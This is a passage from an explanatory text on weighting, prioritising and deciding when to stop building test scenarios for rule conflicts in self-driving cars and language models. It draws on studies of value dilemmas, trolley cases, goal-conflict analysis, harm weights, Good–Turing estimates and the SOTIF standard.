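The weight can be a conflict's frequency, the harm it can do, or the product of the two. This formula applies a common idea from risk analysis and is not a published measure for rule conflicts. It also works for severity and context. For example, if 110 of the 120 S–G conflicts involved waits of less than a minute, a scenario with a ten-minute wait represents only the other ten.

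### How generated conflicts differ from those in use

Generated scenarios are usually a poor substitute for a log of real use, because generators tend to produce clear, high-stakes choices between two options, on topics close to their starting examples.

AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas for language models, has all of these features. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes how its makers started with 1,040 two-way questions about risks from advanced AI, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, and had a language model expand each into ten detailed dilemmas. The resulting dilemmas, up to 10,400 in total, cover at most 1,040 starting questions, and each offers two options.

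To test what the two-way format hides, Mahajan and colleagues let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side. When asked to compare two values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time. In the dilemmas, several Llama models still mostly picked a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B almost never did.

The format also affected how well a model's stated ranking of 16 values matched its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice, and about 0.7 when only the abstract test allowed neutral answers. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained to build a ranking. A forced choice can therefore produce a ranking even if the model has no firm priority.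 But an agent often has to act, and in those cases it cannot give a neutral answer.

Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, used a format closer to ordinary conversation. Their generator, ConflictScope, starts from a list of values that the developer supplies:

1. It samples two values from the list and generates a scenario in which they conflict.
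2. A language model writes a message that a user in that scenario might send.
3. The model under test replies in its own words, and ConflictScope uses the replies to rank the values.

Models gave less support to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy, in the open-ended version than in multiple-choice tests. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions would therefore expect a model to be more protective than it is in conversation.

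They also tried to change the models' priorities by putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt, which improved agreement with that ranking by 14 percent. Mahajan and colleagues report that the gain was about 23 percent for sets of three values but only about 4 percent for sets of six. In their own experiment, they put each model's stated ranking of 16 values in the prompt, and agreement often got worse. Three values form 3 pairs, six values form 15, and sixteen values form 120, so a prompt that works on a small set may fail on a larger one.

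Any generator of this kind needs a filter for realism, to remove situations that no user would bring up, and a filter for genuine conflict, to remove those where one answer serves both values. Neither filter corrects the proportions. If a generator samples pairs evenly, it will produce as many V–L scenarios as S–G ones, however realistic each is. Using a language model to judge realism may make the problem worse, because the model may reject real situations that are rare in its training data. Filtering for disagreement between models, as Zhang and colleagues did, also changes the mix.

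Some fields use more extreme scenarios than others. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Goodness behind a wheel* that research on moral judgment in traffic has focused almost exclusively on life-and-death cases. They instead asked people to judge ordinary driving. The driver's character strongly and consistently affected the judgments, while obeying the rules and avoiding a collision had less reliable effects. Professional ethicists tended to agree about these scenes even when they held different moral theories. Priorities learned from fatal dilemmas may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary situations, such as driving near a slow cyclist.

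In research on language models, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *CLASH*, that earlier work covered only everyday situations. They wrote 345 high-stakes dilemmas and added 3,795 perspectives of people with different values. Models did badly when the right answer was that a person would be torn, a weakness that a test set made only of clear choices would not have revealed. GPT-5 was correct in 24 percent of such cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 51 percent.

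### The dispute over trolley cases

In the trolley problem, introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical version for self-driving cars. A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. The car can hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

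Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, report that the Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions on trolley cases from 2.3 million people. But they think these cases have little direct bearing on self-driving cars, because nearly all the situations the cars encounter are mundane. Manufacturers seem to agree. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of their reports that found no mention of trolley problems, though several companies discussed extreme situations as "edge cases".

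Critics also doubt that a car would ever face the choice as described. Goodall points out that real situations usually offer more than two options. In the tunnel example, the car could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, in case the child moves. The outcomes are also uncertain, since a car may estimate only a 90 percent chance that it has detected a pedestrian and a 70 percent chance that she will step out. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that, given the physics of tyres and the limits of the car's information, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

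Other critics question what engineers can learn from people's answers. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments from such dilemmas too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the options. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* proposes testing for the common sense that examiners assume human drivers have. Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which used trolley cases, recommends studying likelier conflicts, such as how fast a car should go when its passenger has a connection to catch (the pair L–G).

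Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases even assuming they will never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect one another in many real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate something that makes an action right or wrong.

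In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. The motorcycle will kill them if the car brakes, but the car can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. A car designed only to minimise harm would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, such as the difference between causing harm and allowing it. A designer who agrees has found a fault in the harm-minimising rule before such an accident happens.

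Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty similarly. A car that weighs risks needs estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is. Trolley cases help the designer decide what makes an outcome bad, though not how likely it is.

This is a good reason to include some extreme cases, especially in a set for learning priorities, but not to include many. A few P–V scenarios can show whether a car protects a child rather than a parked vehicle. If a hundred more replaced the van scenarios, the set would miss 60 percent of the conflicts in the invented log.

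Extreme cases also need uncertain outcomes. Goodall describes a proposed car that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Facing a likely crash with another vehicle, it might accelerate for a one percent chance of escape instead of braking and accepting a mild collision. A dilemma in which every outcome is certain can't reveal that fault. If Davnall is right about braking, many scenarios that offer a choice of swerves don't reveal priorities, because braking is the least risky action under any ranking that puts safety first.

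Everyday cases can matter for safety too. Goodall mentions a patent for a car that moves away from a truck on one side and toward a small car on the other. The added risk to the small car is tiny each time, but over millions of miles it adds up to crashes.

### Where frequencies come from

Goodall notes that the probabilities in a risk analysis can come from past experience, data, models or educated guesses. The main sources of data on rule conflicts are collision reports, driving logs and conversation logs, all of which give a distorted picture.

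Collision reports include only events that ended in a collision. A car that waits ten minutes behind a van causes no report, so S–G would rarely appear in them, however common it is. The reports are also an unreliable source of severe conflicts, as the near-accident scenarios in ScenicRules showed.

Driving logs include ordinary trips, but the conflicts they record depend on the cars that made them. A fleet that avoids narrow streets will record few C–G conflicts, and a new route planner could quickly change that. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) lists related problems with road tests: it is unclear what old results mean after a change to the car or its operational design domain, and testers can't directly observe the collisions that a safety driver prevents.

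A log records what the car did but not what else it could have done. The planner check described earlier can find those alternatives only if the log contains enough detail to reconstruct the scene.

Conversation logs come from people who already use a model. Those who expect a refusal may have stopped asking, and a few heavy users may account for much of the log. Errors in finding the conflicts also distort the counts. If, for example, one conversation in 1,000 contains a conflict, and a language model labeling the log catches 90 percent of conflicts but also flags one percent of the other conversations, it will flag about 0.9 real conflicts and ten false ones per 1,000 conversations. Only about 8 percent of the flagged conversations contain a conflict, so people need to check them before anyone calculates frequencies.

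If V–S is rare in driving logs but common in collision reports, it probably does a lot of damage when it occurs. The logs provide the frequency of the pair, and comparing them with the collision reports suggests how much harm to assign to it.

### Estimating likelihood without a log

A new system has no log, and requirements engineers face the same problem in goal-conflict analysis, the method that uses the boundary conditions described earlier. Carvalho and colleagues divide this analysis into three stages: identifying conflicts, assessing their likelihood and severity, and resolving them. Luo describes the probability of a boundary condition as an important guide to which conditions engineers should deal with first.

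Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, automated the assessment stage for cases without any data. They treat a history as a sequence of steps, where each fact is either true or false at each step. The method is to:

1. Count the histories of *k* steps that fit the known facts about the domain.
2. Count how many of these reach the conflict for the first time at step *k*.
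3. Divide the second number by the first, and repeat for longer histories.

Degiovanni and colleagues compared two boundary conditions for the mine pump. In the first, high water and methane occur together. Its share is 22 percent at the first step, 2 percent at the tenth and close to zero later. The second starts with high water, no methane and the pump already running, and its share settles at 6.2 percent. They therefore advise engineers to deal with the second condition first.

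The advice depends on what the published shares count. A history counts only when it first reaches a conflict, so the share for methane and high water may fall because most histories have already reached that conflict. Adding up the shares for the first six steps gives a rough estimate of how many histories have reached each conflict by then, about 76 percent for methane and high water and 33 percent for the other condition. This reverses the order of the two.

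They measure severity similarly, by calculating what share of the histories that satisfy a given goal reach the conflict. A low share means that the goal is seldom met when the conflict occurs. For the second boundary condition, the share settles at 1.6 percent for the goal of preventing explosions and 6.5 percent for preventing floods, so the conflict is more severe for preventing explosions. This measure reflects how often a goal fails, whereas the severity numbers used for the car measure how badly it fails.

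The method's main weakness is that it counts every possible history equally. For the car, the method would treat a blocked lane as just as likely as a clear one unless the facts about the domain ruled it out. It can give a provisional order before there is any data, but a developer should replace it once a log exists.

### Adding harm

Weighting conflicts by frequency alone makes rare disasters count for little. Risk analysts usually correct for this by multiplying an event's probability by its magnitude. Goodall illustrates this with a Google patent in which a car considers changing lanes to see past a truck. In the patent's sample values, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, while losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent. Multiplying gives both a risk penalty of 1.

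The next table does the same for the invented log. It divides the ten remaining conflicts among the seven rarer pairs and gives each pair an invented harm weight, where 1 is the harm of a needless wait.

| Pair | Occurrences | Harm of a wrong choice | Occurrences × harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–G | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 30% |
| P–V | 1 | 500 | 500 | 15% |
| P–S | 1 | 500 | 500 | 15% |
| P–C | 1 | 500 | 500 | 15% |
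| V–S | 3 | 100 | 300 | 9% |
| C–G | 40 | 5 | 200 | 6% |
| S–G | 120 | 1 | 120 | 4% |
| V–C | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| V–L | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| L–G | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1% |
| V–G | 2 | 5 | 10 | less than 1% |

S–G drops from first place to seventh, and P–G rises to the top. The set that misses only S–G and C–G now has 90 percent weighted coverage, while it covers 82 percent of pairs and 20 percent of occurrences. All three figures are correct, so a coverage report has to state which weights it uses.

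The harm weights are hard to justify and can overwhelm everything else. Goodall cites US government values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving an hour of one person's travel time. On that scale, one death equals about 4.2 million ten-minute delays. If one in ten wrong choices in P–S were fatal, a single P–S conflict would outweigh all 120 S–G conflicts thousands of times over. Reporting coverage by frequency and by harm separately is therefore better than relying on the product.

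Goodall also warns against using the value of a statistical life when someone is almost certain to die, because that value is meant for comparing safety improvements that reduce expected deaths. He suggests that the weight of a life should rise faster than the probability of death, which would rank the most severe conflicts even higher in the table.

### Prioritised arrays and a minimum for every conflict

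Developers can also use weights to decide which scenarios to build first. A prioritised covering array covers the heaviest combinations first, so if time or money runs out, the combinations left uncovered are mostly lighter ones. The developer gives each level a weight, and the weight of a combination is usually the product of the weights of its levels. If S–G has a weight of 0.6 and a long wait has a weight of 0.1, their combination has a weight of 0.06. An algorithm then builds the array one row, or scenario, at a time, choosing the row whose newly covered combinations have the greatest total weight.

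The product is only an estimate. If vans block the road for longer than other obstacles do, S–G and long waits will occur together more often than the estimated 0.06. When the log is large enough, the developer can count the combinations directly.

The earlier array of 33 rows has three scenarios for each pair, one for each level of the first severity. Suppose the three levels are equally common. Building the most frequent pairs first covers the following shares of the logged conflicts:

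| Rows built | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent pairs first | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Random order, on average | 9% | 18% | 27% | 36% | 100% |

With the combined weights from the harm table, the first 12 rows would instead go to P–G, P–V, P–S and P–C, and would cover 75 percent of the total weight. The finished array is the same in every case.

Weighting can leave a rare, grave or new conflict without a scenario. If a conflict makes up one in 200 entries, there is a 37 percent chance that a log of 200 entries will not contain it. Its estimated frequency is then zero, so its weighted score is zero however large its harm weight. A conflict created by a new rule has the same problem because it has no history.

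The simplest solution is to give every feasible conflict one scenario first, then distribute the rest by weight. Suppose the developer can run 40 scenarios for the 12 conflicts on the car's list. The table compares the two ways of distributing them by frequency.

| Conflict | No floor | Floor of one |
|---|---|---|
| S–G | 24 | 18 |
| C–G | 8 | 7 |
| P–G | 4 | 4 |
| L–G | 2 | 2 |
| The other seven pairs | 2 in all | 8 in all |
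| C–S–G | 0 | 1 |

Without a floor, at least five pairs and the triple have no scenario. The floor fills these gaps by taking six scenarios from S–G and one from C–G. S–G still has 18, which is enough to combine three levels of each severity with light and heavy traffic.

A minimum of one scenario per conflict is low, because it tests only one severity and context. For conflicts that could kill someone, the developer might require at least one scenario for each combination of mild and severe levels. The minimum also applies only to conflicts on the list, so the developer needs another way to estimate how much the list leaves out.

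### When to stop

One such estimate comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a log contains *N* conflicts, and *n*₁ kinds of conflict appear in it exactly once, then

estimated chance that the next conflict is of a new kind = *n*₁ / *N*

Here a kind could be a pair at a particular severity in a particular context. If 12 kinds appear once among 200 conflicts, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent. This is the share of conflicts in the log that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, because exactly 12 of the 200 are the only one of their kind.

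The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides conflicts into kinds. In the harm table, five pairs occur once, so counting by pair gives 2.5 percent. If every recorded detail counted as a difference, all 200 conflicts would be unique and the estimate would be 100 percent. Chance also affects the estimate, since the number of kinds seen once could easily have been 8 or 16 instead of 12, which would give 4 or 8 percent.

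The result is also a share of future conflicts, so it doesn't show how many kinds are missing. The missing 6 percent might consist of three kinds or three hundred.

When a conflict never appears in the log, the developer can use the rule of three to bound its rate. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. This is because an event with probability *p* is absent from all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If C–S–G is missing from the log of 200 conflicts, it could still make up as much as 1.5 percent of all conflicts. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would require a log of 3,000 conflicts without C–S–G.

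The same rule applies to failures. If a car makes the right choice in 200 conflicts drawn at random from use, its error rate is probably below 1.5 percent. With one error, that limit rises to about 2.4 percent. To show that an event happens no more than once in 100 million miles, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without one.

Both calculations assume that the conflicts are independent and come from use. If one van blocked the same street all week and caused 30 of the 120 S–G conflicts, the log contains less information than its size suggests. Counting each street once a day would be safer. Applying the Good–Turing formula to generated scenarios is also misleading, because it estimates how much variety the generator has left. Once the generator stops producing anything new, the estimate falls close to zero, even if none of the scenarios has included a cyclist.

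The developer can check coverage more directly by holding back some real conflicts while building the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, the developer builds the set from the first 200 conflicts and then collects another 100. If 91 of these match a combination of pair, severity and context in the set, the set covers about 91 percent of the conflicts the cars meet, with a margin of roughly six points either way. The developer can then add the missing combinations from the other nine. After that, the 100 conflicts are no longer an independent test of the set, so the next check needs new data.

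Held-out conflicts can also show that the generated scenarios are too easy. If a car makes the right choice in 95 percent of the generated scenarios but only 80 percent of the real ones, the generated set is missing something that matters, even if it covers every combination on the list.

A developer could combine these checks into a stopping rule before building the scenario set, which would make it harder to stop as soon as the results look good. For example, the rule might be to stop when every feasible conflict has its minimum number of scenarios, the Good–Turing estimate is below 2 percent, and the set covers at least 95 percent of the held-out conflicts. These thresholds are arbitrary, and systems that can cause serious harm need stricter ones.

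### What SOTIF and rulebooks ask for

The car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or abilities are not good enough. An example would be a car that resolves a rule conflict wrongly because its designer ranked the rules badly.

Collin and colleagues, who worked for a joint venture of Hyundai and the car-technology company Aptiv, applied rulebooks to the 2019 version of this guidance. The guidance distinguishes verification, which mainly deals with known unsafe scenarios, from validation, which mainly deals with unknown ones. For rule conflicts, the floor and the covering array serve verification, while the Good–Turing estimate and the held-out conflicts serve validation.

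With a rulebook, engineers who verify a car don't have to write down the correct behaviour for each scenario. Collin and colleagues demonstrate this with three rules, which are, from highest to lowest priority, to keep clearance, stay in the lane and reach the goal in zero time. No car can fully satisfy the third rule, but it makes faster paths better than slower ones when the paths are equal on the first two rules.

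They then place a parked car in the lane, as in the van example. If the lane is wide enough, the best path passes the parked car without crossing the line; otherwise, the best path is to stop and wait indefinitely. Engineers who don't want that result have to change the rulebook, for instance by allowing less clearance at low speed. With this scenario, they can find the problem in the specification before anyone has programmed a car to follow it.

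For validation, engineers expose the car to a representative sample of driving. Collin and colleagues suggest tagging each scenario the car meets with the number and priority of the rules it violated, then directing further tests towards the most critical scenarios. This finds dangerous situations faster than random driving, but the directed tests aren't a representative sample, so their results can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur. The tags also miss some important conflicts. A car that correctly waits behind a van violates only the lowest-ranked rule, so the scenario looks unimportant even though it tests whether the car follows the priority order between rules.

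The guidance asks for both scenario tests and statistical evidence, but Collin and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how many scenarios are enough. They recommend using rule violations as an early warning. If a car keeps its clearance and stays in its lane in situations its developers didn't anticipate, it may be ready for the long final round of driving. Changing the car during that round may invalidate the statistics. If the designer swaps S and G after 150 conflicts without an error, those 150 no longer count towards the 200 needed for the 1.5 percent limit.
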